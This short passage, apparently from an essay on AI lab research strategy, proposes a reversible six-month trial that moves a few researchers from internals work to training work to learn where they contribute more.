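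A laboratory could start by moving a few researchers from internals to training for six months and giving them the same faults to fix as the colleagues who stay behind. It would learn where they contribute more, and could move them back if that is internals.
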